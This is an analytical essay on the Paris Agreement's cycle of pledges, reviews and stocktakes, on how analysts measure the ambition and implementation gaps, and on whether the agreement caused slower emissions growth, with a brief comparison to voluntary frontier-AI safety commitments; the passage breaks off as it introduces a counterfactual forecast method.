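# Pledge and Review: What the Paris Climate Agreement's Record Means for International AI Commitments

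## How the Paris Agreement's cycle of pledges and reviews works

The Paris Agreement is an international treaty on climate change. Delegates of 195 countries adopted it on 12 December 2015, and it entered into force on 4 November 2016. Its parties aim to keep the rise in average global temperature well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. The treaty leaves national emission cuts to each government, which writes its own climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and renews it every five years. Between pledges, governments report on their progress, experts review the reports, and the parties together assess how far the world still is from the goal. Each new pledge should go beyond the last, an expectation known as the "ratchet".

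The Paris Agreement uses pledge and review, an arrangement in which participants set their own commitments and then submit to common reporting and review. In *Paris*, Keohane and Oppenheimer (2016) saw this approach as a decisive break with the targets and timetables of earlier climate diplomacy. Promises about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have so far taken a similar voluntary form, so the Paris Agreement's ten-year record offers some evidence on whether such promises change behavior.

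### From Kyoto to Paris

The Paris Agreement's parent treaty, the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), set only a non-binding emissions target for developed countries (Bodansky 2016, *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*). By 1996 a large majority of governments wanted legally binding targets, which were included in the Kyoto Protocol in 1997.

Held and Roger's *Three Models of Global Climate Governance* traces Kyoto's design to the Montreal Protocol, the successful 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Kyoto set an overall emissions cut of 5 percent below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012, and each wealthy country negotiated its own target, which then became legally binding. A government could choose its own policies, trade emission rights or pay for projects in developing countries to meet its target. If it missed, it faced a stricter target in the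 next period. Developing countries had no targets and resisted even voluntary ones, because in their view the rich countries had caused the problem.

As a group, the wealthy countries in the Kyoto Protocol complied, but Falkner (2016), in *The Paris Agreement and the new logic of international climate politics*, points out that this did little to slow global emissions. By Bodansky's figure, Kyoto's targets applied to countries with about a quarter of world emissions when the protocol came into force. The United States never ratified it, partly because China, India and other large emerging economies had no targets. Russia met its target without trying because much of its industry had collapsed after communism. Canada missed its target and avoided the penalty by withdrawing. Japan and Russia then declined to take on new targets. Global emissions rose for years despite good compliance, so judging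 a system of commitments by its compliance rate alone can be misleading.

At Copenhagen in 2009, governments meant to agree on a bigger successor to the Kyoto Protocol. Diplomats achieved almost nothing in two weeks of talks, and in the final days a small group of leaders, including Barack Obama, Wen Jiabao and Manmohan Singh, settled on a system of voluntary pledges. Several states objected, including Bolivia, Sudan and Tuvalu, and because the conference works by consensus, it could only "take note" of the resulting Copenhagen Accord. A year later, in Cancún, the conference wrote most of the Accord into its formal decisions. The UN's climate secretariat recorded the pledges as they came. Some were figures that an outsider could check, but others, according to Held and Roger, promised little more than business as usual or were too vague to evaluate. Still, large developing emitters had for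 the first time offered to act without waiting for rich countries to deliver on their earlier commitments.

The Copenhagen conference did not produce a treaty. In Durban in 2011, governments agreed to negotiate "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force", applicable to all parties. The last phrase had no accepted meaning, which was useful because the European Union could read it as a treaty and India as something less. The ambiguity lasted until early 2015, by which time negotiators had tacitly accepted that the agreement would be a treaty. Under the Paris Agreement, countries still set their own pledges, as they did under Copenhagen, but they now have legal duties to renew them, report on them and accept a review.

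Falkner gives two reasons why this approach worked where Kyoto's had stalled. First, nobody could force a major power into drastic cuts, and letting governments set their own pledges spared them the fight over who owes how much. Second, domestic conditions had become more favorable. The number of climate laws and policies worldwide rose from 426 at the time of Copenhagen to 804 by the end of 2014, and the price of solar modules had been falling by about 10 percent a year since 1980. Many governments therefore arrived in Paris already doing part of what they pledged, which makes it harder to credit the agreement with the result.

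Self-set pledges also give less leverage to the countries that suffer most from climate damage. When states negotiate common rules, these countries can withhold their consent until the rules get stronger, but another country's pledge doesn't need their consent. IISD's *The Paradox of Pledging* (2021) reports a widespread worry that pledging leads to the lowest common denominator, though it found no systematic study comparing the ambition of pledging treaties with that of treaties built on common rules.

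### One cycle, step by step

The cycle starts with pledges, called nationally determined contributions (NDCs). Article 4 of the *Paris Agreement* obliges each party to prepare, communicate and maintain successive NDCs and to submit a new one every five years to a public registry. Under the treaty, each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the current one and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition", but the treaty gives no measure of either, and no outside body approves a pledge before it enters the registry. Developed countries should pledge absolute emissions cuts across the whole economy. Developing countries may pledge less for now but are encouraged to move towards economy-wide targets over time.

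When governments adopted the treaty, they listed what a pledge may contain (UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-first session*, 2016): a base year, a time frame, the sectors and gases it covers, the assumptions behind the figures, and the country's own account of why its pledge is fair and ambitious. They also set the deadline for pledges at nine to twelve months before the year's climate conference, which gives the secretariat time to add them up. The 2018 Katowice rulebook requires countries with a numerical target to state its base year and scope. Under Article 4.11, a party may adjust its pledge at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". *Legal Issues Related to the Paris Agreement* points out that this wording encourages a stronger pledge without forbidding a weaker one.

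Under Article 13, each party must then regularly report an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions and the information needed to track progress towards its pledge. The Paris conference decided that parties must submit this information, known as the biennial transparency report, at least every two years, except for the least developed countries and small island states. In a technical expert review, a team of experts then considers how the party is implementing its pledge, checks whether the report follows the common guidelines and identifies areas for improvement. The team may not judge whether the pledge itself is adequate. Parties then discuss one another's efforts in a session called "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress". Article 13 requires the whole process to be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive" and respectful of national sovereignty, with extra flexibility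 for developing countries that lack the capacity to report in full.

The global stocktake, under Article 14, assesses the parties' collective progress and does not evaluate individual countries. It has three stages: collecting information, a technical assessment, and political talks about what the findings imply. The outcome "shall inform" the next round of pledges "in a nationally determined manner". Even if the stocktake finds that the world is far off course, each government decides whether and how to change its pledge.

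Article 15 sets up an expert committee on implementation and compliance, which reports to the parties every year and must work in a way that is "transparent, non-adversarial and non-punitive". Paris has no equivalent of Kyoto's penalty of a stricter target. Under Article 28, a party may give notice of withdrawal three years after the treaty has entered into force for it, and the exit takes effect a year later. Leaving the 1992 convention counts as leaving Paris too. The United States has chosen to withdraw from both, as Cogswell (2026) notes in *What the Paris Agreement Was Built to Do*.

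### The calendar to 2030

Pledges are due in 2020, 2025 and every fifth year after that, according to Bodansky's reading of the Paris decision. The treaty sets the first stocktake for 2023 and later ones at five-year intervals. The second is now under way, and UNFCCC's *The second global stocktake* gives its timetable.

| When | Step |
|---|---|
| 2015–2016 | First pledges, due at the latest when a country ratifies |
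| 2018 | Dialogue on collective progress, ahead of the first full stocktake |
| 2020 | New or updated pledges due |
| 2023 | First global stocktake ends |
| End of 2024 | First biennial transparency reports due |
| 2025 | New pledges due, with targets for 2035 |
| November 2026 | Second global stocktake begins |
| 31 December 2026 | Second biennial transparency reports due |
| 28 February 2027 | Last day for submissions to the stocktake |
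| June 2027 | Technical assessment begins |
| November 2028 | Second global stocktake ends |
| End of 2028 | Third biennial transparency reports due |
| 2030 | New pledges due, informed by the second stocktake |

Each stocktake ends about two years before the next pledges are due, so that governments can use its findings when they write those pledges. The pledges of 2025 were the first to follow a full stocktake, and the OECD's *Preparing the ground for the second global stocktake* treats the agreement's first policy cycle as complete. The second stocktake opened on 18 November 2026 and is the last that will finish before 2030, as Roychowdhury (2026) notes in *Global Stock Take 2 at COP31*.

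Governments follow this calendar loosely. *The Paris Agreement Turns 10* (Kustova, Dietz and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 25 parties had submitted their pledges for 2035 by the middle of 2025, and that the European Union, China and India were among the late ones. The number had reached 167 by 18 November 2026, according to a draft text from the most recent climate conference, the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), which also counted 140 first transparency reports.

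COP31 in Antalya did not adopt a cover decision. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable nations rejected the final version, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels, while many developing countries criticised the lack of progress on climate finance. Delegates also failed to agree on guidance about the features of NDCs, so that item moves automatically to the next session, as Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. The cycle continues because the treaty and earlier decisions set its dates. A failed conference can leave the rules for pledges unfinished, but countries must still make pledges.

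### What is binding and what is not

The treaty binds governments to a procedure. According to Bodansky, "shall" generally creates a legal obligation, "should" makes a recommendation, and "will" expresses what the parties expect. The treaty uses "shall" for each party's duties to submit a pledge every five years, explain it, account for it and report on it. A government that never submits a pledge is therefore in breach of international law, but missing a pledged target is not itself a breach. The legal status of the ratchet, under which each new pledge goes further than the last, is less clear. Bodansky lists this progression alongside the binding duty to submit, yet Article 4.3 uses "will" for it.

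Negotiators fought hard over this boundary. They could not agree on a duty to "achieve" the pledges, because it would have given them the same status as the Kyoto targets that the United States, China and India had already rejected. The European Union therefore asked for a duty to "implement" them, meaning an obligation to make the effort whatever the result, but the United States would not accept that either. In Article 4.2, the parties agreed instead that they shall "pursue domestic mitigation measures" with the aim of achieving the objectives of their pledges. Bodansky argues that this sentence creates no individual duty to implement, because parties need only pursue measures and a very similar "aim" in the 1992 convention never counted as an obligation.

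The United States took this position because the president could join without a new Senate vote only if the agreement's duties were procedural, repeated what the Senate had approved in 1992 or matched existing US law. This explains the last dispute of the Paris conference, over a single word in the sentence on economy-wide targets for developed countries. The final draft had "shall" instead of "should", and the conference adopted the text only after correcting it.

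Some lawyers read Article 4.2 more broadly, as a duty to take adequate measures. The International Court of Justice supported this reading in a July 2025 advisory opinion, concluding that parties must act with due diligence and take measures capable of achieving their pledges. Even so, a government that makes a serious effort but misses its pledge has not broken any rule.

The EU thought binding targets would make governments more likely to act. The United States replied that fewer countries would join, or that they would pledge less for fear of failing. Bodansky, writing in 2016, found no empirical study that settled the question. In place of binding targets, the agreement relies on reports and reviews to expose poor performance. Both sides assumed that this exposure would hurt the reputation of a government that missed its pledge and give its critics at home something to use against it,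 and the whole design depends on that assumption.

### The two gaps

A pledge system can fall short in two ways. The ambition gap is the difference between what the pledges would achieve if all were kept and what the collective goal requires. The implementation gap is the difference between what current policies will achieve and what the pledges promise.

A hypothetical world emits 100 tonnes a year. To reach its goal, it must cut annual emissions to 60 tonnes by 2035. If every country keeps its pledge, the world will emit 75 tonnes that year. Under current policies, it will emit 85 tonnes.

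- Ambition gap: 75 − 60 = 15 tonnes
- Implementation gap: 85 − 75 = 10 tonnes

The two gaps add up to 25 tonnes, the distance from current policies to the goal (85 − 60), whatever the countries pledge. If they announce bolder pledges that add up to 65 tonnes but don't change their policies, the ambition gap shrinks to 5 and the implementation gap grows to 20. If they weaken their pledges to 84 tonnes, the implementation gap shrinks to 1 and the ambition gap grows to 24. Emissions stay at 85 tonnes in both cases. If the pledges add up to 90, the countries will beat them without doing anything, as Russia did under Kyoto. The total gap shrinks only through a change in policy or in something else that drives emissions, so a claim that one gap has narrowed means little unless one knows what happened to the other.

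Governments knew about the ambition gap in 2015. In the decision adopting the agreement, they noted "with concern" that their first pledges would lead to emissions of 55 billion tonnes in 2030, while staying within the 2 °C limit required 40 billion. They accepted this shortfall of 15 billion tonnes a year and relied on the ratchet to close it. The implementation gap is harder to measure, partly because many pledges are conditional. Kustova and colleagues report that by 2024, 111 of the 195 parties had submitted pledges that depend on finance, technical help or other support from abroad. For those countries, the size of the gap depends on whether one counts the conditional part.

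### AI commitments that could go through such a cycle

Four sets of AI commitments could be given the same treatment. In declarations at a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023, governments promised to cooperate on identifying and managing AI risks. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, promised to publish a safety framework, which sets out their rules for testing models for severe risks and for acting when a risk threshold is reached. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. The G7 governments issued a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, and organisations that choose to take part report how they follow it through the Hiroshima reporting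 framework, a questionnaire run by the OECD. At the United Nations, member states agreed in 2025 to hold a global dialogue on AI governance and set up an independent scientific panel, but no state pledged a measure of its own.

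## Whether pledges and emissions have moved closer together

Current policies and pledges both point to less warming than they did when the Paris Agreement was new. Global emissions have grown about half as fast since then as before, but they are still higher than in 2015, and no one can show that the gap between policies and pledges has narrowed. Two published gaps shrank in 2026, one because analysts replaced a benchmark that the world could no longer reach, and the other largely because the United States no longer has a pledge that it could fall short of.

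The best-known estimates come from the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) annual Emissions Gap Report. The blog Desdemona Despair (2026) reposted UNEP's summary of the latest edition, from October 2026.

### How analysts calculate the gaps

Analysts start by adding up the world's greenhouse gas emissions, including those from forests and other land use. They convert each gas into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. UNEP's total for 2025 is 58.4 gigatonnes (Gt, or billion tonnes), give or take 5.5.

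They then estimate the three levels that define the gaps for a future year, usually 2030 or 2035. Hooijschuur, den Elzen and colleagues (2026), in *The new NDCs for 2035*, did this for PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency. Their results imply these levels for 2035:

- Current policies: about 54 to 55.5 Gt
- Pledges that don't depend on outside support: 51 to 51.5 Gt
- A path that passes 1.5 °C by a wide margin and later returns to it: about 35 Gt

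The implementation gap is therefore 3 to 4 Gt and the ambition gap about 16 Gt. If every government kept its pledge, that would close at most a fifth of the total gap between current policies and that path, and the rest would require cuts that no government has pledged.

Estimating the pledge level takes some judgment. Of 180 parties with an active pledge, only 104 had submitted a new one with a 2035 emissions target by the end of March 2026. For the others, Hooijschuur and colleagues assume the level pledged for 2030. For countries with no active pledge, such as the United States, they use the emissions expected under current policies. The pledges of China and India are hard to convert into tonnes because the result depends on future economic growth and on a peak in emissions that neither country has specified.

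Some pledges also allow a country to emit more than it is already on course to emit. Suppose one country pledges to emit no more than 20 tonnes and is heading for 25, while another pledges 40 and is heading for 35. The pledges and the projected emissions under current policies both total 60 tonnes, so the implementation gap is zero. But the second country is unlikely to emit 5 extra tonnes just because its pledge allows it. Analysts at PBL would count 35 tonnes for that country instead of 40, which lowers the pledge total to 55 and makes the gap 5. Climate Action Tracker, a research project that follows governments' climate policies, uses the same rule in *Without rapid climate action, the world is heading to irrecoverable overshoot* (2026).

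To estimate warming, analysts extend each set of emissions to 2100 and run the result through a climate model. UNEP reports the level that warming has a 66 percent chance of staying below. *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (Jendrischik, 2026) puts that level at 2.8 °C under today's policies, which leaves about a one-in-three chance of more warming and a one-in-ten chance of more than 3.4 °C.

### The record from 2015 to 2026

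| Year of estimate | Warming by 2100 under current policies | Warming by 2100 if countries keep their pledges | Annual emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 4 °C | – | about 54 Gt (2015) |
| 2019 | – | 3.2 °C | about 56 Gt (2019) |
| 2024 | 3.1 °C | 2.6–2.8 °C | about 56 Gt (2023) |
| 2025 | 2.8 °C | 2.3–2.5 °C | 57.7 Gt (2024) |
| 2026 | 2.8 °C | 2.6 °C | 58.4 Gt (2025) |

The 2015 warming figure is approximate and comes from the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The 2019 figure comes from Scoop's *UN emissions report*, a news story on that year's UNEP report. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) gives the figures for 2024 and 2025, and ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground in fight to curb climate* (2026) gives those for 2026. The first three emissions figures are calculations. The 2015 figure was calculated by working back from the 2025 total at UNEP's average growth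 rate, the 2019 figure from the PBL percentages, and the 2023 figure from the 2.3 percent growth that Dawn reports for 2024.

The emissions column mixes several editions of the data, so small differences between rows mean little. In 2025, UNEP put 2024 emissions at 57.7 Gt, but the 2026 report implies about 58.5 Gt for that year. This 0.8 Gt revision is eight times the 0.1 Gt drop that UNEP estimates for 2025.

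Expected warming under current policies fell by more than a degree while annual emissions rose by about 4 Gt. This is possible because warming in 2100 depends on emissions over the whole century, and analysts now expect far less growth than they once did. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) gives average growth of 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and 0.8 percent since 2016. Over ten years, the earlier rate would raise emissions by about 18 percent and the later rate by about 8 percent. These figures don't show how much of the slowdown the agreement caused.

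The slowdown is uneven. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 Gt, while 124 countries raised theirs by 7.2 Gt. ABC News applies these two counts to 2025 alone, but UNEP's summary gives them for the decade.

The small drop in emissions in 2025 is not good evidence of a peak either. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels rose by 0.4 to 1.1 percent, according to Carbon Brief, and emissions of nitrous oxide and fluorinated gases rose faster. Land-use emissions fell by about 0.5 Gt, partly because fewer forests burned than in 2024, and this offset the increases. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist at Imperial College London who contributed to the UNEP report, warns that land-use emissions are highly uncertain and swing from year to year. UNEP considers it too soon to conclude that emissions have plateaued.

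The pledges themselves have changed less than the temperature figures suggest. UNEP now expects emissions to fall by 5 to 8 percent between 2025 and 2030 if countries fully meet their pledges. That would bring emissions to 54 to 55.5 Gt, almost the same as the 55 Gt expected under the first pledges of 2015. This comparison somewhat understates how much the pledges have improved, because statisticians have revised past emissions upwards and the United States has dropped out of the total. But the last round of pledges did little for 2030. Hooijschuur and colleagues count only about 15 parties, together producing 1 percent of global emissions, that used their new submissions to update their 2030 targets.

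### Why the estimates differ

According to UNEP's 2026 report, the new pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent by 2035, but a 45 percent cut is needed. The UNFCCC's synthesis report of October 2026 estimates a cut of only 6 to 9 percent. Hooijschuur and colleagues find 8 to 9 percent, or about 11 percent if poorer countries get the support that some pledges depend on.

Much of this disagreement comes from the base year. UNEP measures cuts from 2025, while the PBL team measures them from 2019, when emissions were lower, at about 56 Gt, so the same pledge looks like a deeper cut under UNEP's method. The team's 51 to 51.5 Gt is 8 to 9 percent below the 2019 level but 12 to 13 percent below UNEP's figure for 2025. Likewise, a cut of 6 to 9 percent from 2019 would be 10 to 13 percent from 2025.

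The change of base year also hides a deterioration. In its 2025 report, UNEP expected full pledges to bring emissions in 2035 about 15 percent below 2019 levels, to about 48 Gt, and warned that the US withdrawal would change the figure. The following year's estimate was 11 to 15 percent below 2025 levels, or 50 to 52 Gt.

Conditional pledges account for most of the range within each estimate. Hooijschuur and colleagues put their effect at about 1.5 Gt in 2035. Meeting them can make the difference between rising and falling emissions. In *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions*, the International Energy Agency expects the new pledges to let carbon dioxide emissions from energy grow by 0.4 percent a year until 2035. If countries also meet their conditional pledges in full and on time, these emissions fall by 0.3 percent a year.

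Estimates of pledged emissions also depend on how many countries' pledges they cover. Mongabay India's *As global emissions start to drop UN warns acceleration on climate action* (2025) reports that the UNFCCC's November 2025 update covered 113 parties that produced about 69 percent of global emissions in 2019. A global estimate has to fill in the remaining 31 percent with older pledges or current policies. The total can change when a late pledge arrives, even if the country only confirms what analysts had assumed.

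The temperature estimates are closer together. Climate Action Tracker expects 2.7 °C of warming under current policies, within a range of 2.2 to 3.4 °C, and 2.6 °C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets. Climate Resource's *One year on* (January 2026) gives 2.5 to 2.9 °C under current policies and 2.3 to 2.6 °C with the 2035 pledges. UNEP's 2026 report uses some of Climate Action Tracker's 2025 data, so agreement between those two is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

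Headlines sometimes give much lower estimates of warming because they include countries' promises to reach net zero, usually around mid-century. A country reaches net zero when it removes as much greenhouse gas as it emits. Climate Action Tracker's estimate drops from 2.6 to 2.1 °C when it adds binding long-term targets, and to 1.9 °C when it counts every target that governments have announced. Most of these targets fall due long after the current governments will have left office.

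### How a new benchmark shrank the ambition gap

UNEP's 2026 report puts the ambition gap for 2035 at 16 Gt. With the previous year's benchmark, the path against which UNEP measures pledges, the gap would have been 25 Gt. Both figures use the same emissions and assume that countries also keep their conditional pledges, so the 9 Gt difference comes entirely from the change in benchmark.

The old benchmark came from scenarios that researchers built between 2015 and 2020 for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. In these scenarios, emissions began to fall steeply around 2020, and warming exceeded 1.5 °C by less than 0.1 °C or not at all. The best-known target from them was a 43 percent cut in emissions between 2019 and 2030. Emissions have instead kept growing, and according to Jendrischik they are now almost 80 percent above that target level.

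UNEP concluded that the old path was no longer achievable and replaced it with what it calls the lowest possible 1.5 °C overshoot scenario, in which steep cuts start in 2025. An overshoot is a period in which warming exceeds the limit before coming back down. On the new path, warming has a 66 percent chance of peaking at no more than 1.7 to 1.8 °C and about a 50 percent chance of returning to 1.5 °C by 2100.

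The new path starts later and from a higher level, so it allows more emissions in 2035 and the pledges miss it by less. But emissions would have to fall faster, by 5.7 percent a year from 2025 to 2035, compared with 5.0 percent a year on the old path. The world would also have to remove about 320 Gt of carbon dioxide from the air over the century and store it permanently. Renewable Matter's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026) equates this to roughly eight years of global carbon dioxide emissions, and UNEP is unsure whether anyone can remove and store that much.

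Rogelj warns that the smaller gap is not a sign of progress, calling it "a smaller gap but a worse future." Hooijschuur and colleagues made a similar switch a few months earlier and also found a smaller gap. In their analysis, 2035 emissions under unconditional pledges would exceed the old 1.5 °C scenarios by 28 to 29 Gt and a newer one, with a high overshoot, by 16 Gt.

The effect is even larger over the whole decade. Emissions under the first pledges would have exceeded the 2 °C path for 2030, which then allowed 40 Gt, by 15 Gt. UNEP's updated path for the same goal requires a cut of 11 percent between 2025 and 2030, to about 52 Gt. The pledges, still at 54 to 55.5 Gt, now exceed that level by only 2 to 3.5 Gt. The two paths come from different generations of models, so the comparison is rough, but nearly all of the apparent improvement comes from the higher benchmark.

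UNEP had good reason to change the benchmark, because a path that starts in 2020 is no use to a government planning policy in 2026. But a benchmark defined as the best outcome still possible moves towards the pledges every time governments delay, so the gap can shrink because governments have failed to act. UNEP dealt with this by showing the old path as a hatched band next to the new one in its main chart, so that readers can see both gaps.

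The ambition gap is growing when pledges are measured against a fixed benchmark. Hooijschuur and colleagues compare the pledges for 2030 and 2035 with the same scenarios and find that the gap to the 1.5 °C path widens between those years by 6 Gt with the older set of scenarios and by about 8.5 Gt with the newer set. Pledged emissions fall by around 2.5 Gt, but the 1.5 °C path requires a much faster fall.

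### Whether the implementation gap shrank

In its 2025 report, UNEP projected 2.8 °C of warming under current policies and 2.3 to 2.5 °C if countries kept their pledges. A year later, the projection under current policies was still 2.8 °C, but the projection under the pledges had risen to 2.6 °C. The gap between the two shrank from 0.3–0.5 °C to 0.2 °C, which brought governments closer to their pledges on paper, but only because the projection under the pledges had risen.

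UNEP attributes the higher pledge figure to the formal withdrawal of the United States and to revised estimates of past emissions, as quoted by ABC News. The pledges that other countries had submitted since the previous edition made a negligible difference to expected warming, Renewable Matter reports. The US withdrawal removed one very large pledge, but other countries did not, on the whole, weaken theirs in 2026.

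The disappearance of the US pledge narrows the gap almost automatically, even if the country emits exactly as much as before. While the United States had a pledge, analysts counted its pledged emissions in one total and its higher, policy-based emissions in the other. Without a pledge, they count its policy-based emissions in both, so its own implementation gap drops to zero. GreentechLead's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) lists the United States and Brazil as the two largest contributors to the 2.8 Gt by which new G20 pledges would have lowered emissions in 2035, compared with current policies.

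The size of this effect depends on which of last year's figures is used as the baseline. ABC News describes the increase as about 0.1 °C, which implies a baseline of 2.5 °C, the upper end of the earlier range. The lower end probably assumes that countries also keep their conditional pledges. UNEP predicted in 2025 that the US withdrawal would add 0.1 °C, and Climate Action Tracker's more precise estimate is 0.06 to 0.07 °C. The missing US pledge therefore explains roughly two thirds of a 0.1 °C increase, and revised data can account for the rest.

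Even this division is more precise than the figures allow. UNEP rounds each temperature to a tenth of a degree, so each may be off by up to 0.05 °C. The gap between two temperatures may then be off by up to 0.1 °C, and the change in that gap from one year to the next by up to 0.2 °C. If we compare 2.5 °C with 2.6 °C, the implementation gap shrank by 0.1 °C, but rounding alone could produce that change.

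Climate Action Tracker's figures moved the other way. Its estimate of warming under current policies rose from 2.6 to 2.7 °C, while its estimate under the 2030 and 2035 targets stayed at 2.6 °C, which opened a gap of 0.1 °C. The project had already removed the US pledge in its 2025 update, and it attributes the latest rise mostly to updated historical data and refined projections. Neither series gives evidence that governments did more in 2026 to carry out their pledges.

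Measured in tonnes, the gap has not closed either. Hooijschuur and colleagues, who also leave out the US pledge, put the implementation gap at around 2.5 Gt in 2030 and 3 to 4 Gt in 2035, and they do not consider the increase significant. Their result depends heavily on the rule for pledges that are weaker than current policies. Taking every pledge literally raises pledged emissions in 2035 by 6 to 6.8 Gt, to more than current policies would produce. The implementation gap is then roughly minus 2 to minus 4 Gt, and the world appears to be on course to emit less than it pledged. The choice of rule affects the gap much more than any change in the published figure since 2024.

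The clearest improvement in the record came a year earlier, between UNEP's 2024 and 2025 reports. Expected warming fell by 0.3 °C under both current policies and the pledges, so the implementation gap did not change. UNEP concluded that the new pledges had "barely moved the needle". It attributed 0.1 °C of the improvement to changes in method and expected the US withdrawal to cancel another 0.1 °C.

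### Whether G20 members will meet their 2030 pledges

The G20 group of large economies, excluding the African Union, produces 76 percent of global emissions, so the global gap depends mainly on its members. Their emissions, not counting land use, rose by 0.7 percent in 2025. UNEP found that year that the members as a group were not on course to meet their 2030 pledges. *UN Emissions Gap Report 2025*, Japan Beyond Coal's summary of that assessment, shows that seven members were likely to reach their unconditional targets and that no member had strengthened its 2030 target.

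A wider survey, NewClimate Institute, PBL and IIASA's *Progress of major emitters towards climate targets* (2025), is more encouraging. It projects emissions in 25 large economies and finds 15 likely to meet their unconditional 2030 targets under existing policies. Only six are likely to meet their newer targets for 2035. Some of that drop is to be expected, since governments have had less time to pass the necessary laws, but most of these countries still need new policies to meet their 2035 targets.

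Whether a country is on track to meet its pledge is a poor measure of its effort. Rogelj notes that countries on course to meet their pledges have typically set targets much weaker than what current trends would deliver. In PBL's figures for 2035, China, India and Russia have pledged less than their current policies are likely to achieve, so they could meet their pledges without doing anything more. The pledges of the EU, Japan and South Africa roughly match their current policies. Brazil has a large implementation gap because its new pledge requires significant cuts. Ranking countries by whether they keep their pledges would therefore place Russia above Brazil, even though Brazil has pledged a bigger change from its current policies.

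Changes in the two largest economies can also outweigh the pledges of many smaller ones. GreentechLead reports that China's emissions probably peaked around 2025 and could fall by up to 1.4 Gt by 2030, mainly because it is rapidly expanding renewable energy. Projected US emissions rose by about 1 Gt after the government rolled back climate policies. Because the United States no longer has a pledge, this increase does not count toward any country's implementation gap, although it still adds to global emissions.

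Until recently, outsiders had to judge progress from their own projections. They can now check it against what governments report in the first biennial transparency reports. Elliott (2026) uses these reports to examine the G20's 2030 targets in *G20 Countries Have Submitted Climate Progress Reports for the First Time*, an analysis for the World Resources Institute, and calls the results "sobering". Elliott also asks why anyone should trust the pledges for 2035 if large economies cannot show that they are carrying out the earlier ones. The institute calculates that even full delivery of the new pledges would close less than 6 percent of the gap to 1.5 °C.

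## How much of the change the agreement caused

In November 2026, negotiators at COP31 in Antalya drafted a decision acknowledging "that the Paris Agreement is working". As evidence, the UNFCCC draft cites a fall in expected warming, from more than 4 °C "according to some projections" before the agreement to around 2.6 °C if governments fully carry out their climate plans. The conference never adopted the decision, but the agreement's supporters often make the same argument.

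Expected warming has fallen, but no study has settled how much of that fall the agreement caused. On a generous reading of the best statistical evidence, global carbon dioxide emissions in 2024 were about 6 percent lower than they would have been without the agreement, but the same evidence is also compatible with no effect.

### The baseline behind the claim

Comparing 2.6 °C with projections above 4 °C mixes two kinds of estimate. The 2.6 °C figure assumes that every government keeps its pledge, while the projections above 4 °C did not. UNEP's estimate under current policies is 2.8 °C, so a fairer comparison already reduces the improvement by 0.2 °C.

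The warming forecast used as the starting point matters far more. In October 2015, Climate Action Tracker expected 3.6 °C of warming under the policies of the time, according to a defense of the agreement in EnergyNow (2025). *Mitigation efforts to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and meet the Paris Agreement* (Jiang, Shi and Raftery, 2025) gives a much lower starting point of 2.6 °C, by extrapolating from trends in population, income and carbon use up to 2015. With data up to 2024, the same method gives 2.4 °C.

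| Estimate | Before Paris | Latest | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| COP31 draft | more than 4 °C | about 2.6 °C | more than 1.4 °C |
| Climate Action Tracker, current policies | 3.6 °C | 2.6–2.7 °C | 0.9–1.0 °C |
| Jiang and colleagues, past trends | 2.6 °C | 2.4 °C | 0.2 °C |

Jiang and colleagues derive warming from carbon dioxide alone, so their estimates are hard to compare with the others. Still, the agreement's apparent achievement varies by a factor of seven, depending on how much warming one thinks the world was heading for in 2015.

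Very high baselines usually come from scenarios that researchers wrote for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Jiang and colleagues point out that the researchers designed these scenarios to span a wide range of possible futures and did not assign them probabilities. A reader who treats one of the higher scenarios as the expected future will credit Paris with preventing something that may never have been likely. *Reassessing the World's Climate Victories*, from the free-market think tank AEI, makes this objection to a UNFCCC graph of emissions projected before and after Paris. The UNFCCC attributes the large gap between the two projections to policies under the agreement, while AEI attributes it to a change in the forecasts.

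### What a fair test would need

The agreement's effect is the difference between two quantities:

effect = emissions with the agreement − emissions without it

The effect of the Paris Agreement is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if governments had never reached it. Nobody can observe the second, known as the counterfactual, so every estimate of the effect depends on what the researcher assumes about it.

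The simplest way to estimate the agreement's effect is to compare emissions growth before and after it. Smeeton's *Paris Agreement at ten*, an analysis for the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, finds that carbon dioxide emissions grew by 1.70 percent a year in the decade before Paris and by 0.32 percent a year since. Crediting Paris with the whole slowdown assumes that emissions would otherwise have kept growing at the old rate. But falling solar prices and the climate laws that governments had already passed would probably have slowed that growth anyway.

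The agreement's effect is also hard to separate from these other causes. If the agreement encouraged governments to subsidize solar power, and the extra demand lowered prices, a study that holds solar prices constant would miss part of the agreement's effect. But a study that ignores prices would attribute the results of decades of earlier engineering to the agreement.

It is also unclear what would have happened without the Paris Agreement. If the 2015 talks had failed, governments might have kept making voluntary pledges, as they had since Copenhagen, or they might have lost interest. The agreement deserves little credit for the change if they would have kept pledging, but a good deal if they would have lost interest.

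### Emissions compared with earlier trends

Jiang and colleagues fill in the counterfactual with a forecast. They treat carbon dioxide emissions as the product of three factors:

emissions = population × GDP per person × carbon intensity

Carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output, is the factor that climate policy can most easily change. The forecast uses only data from 1960 to 2015, so it indicates where the world was heading before governments acted on the agreement.

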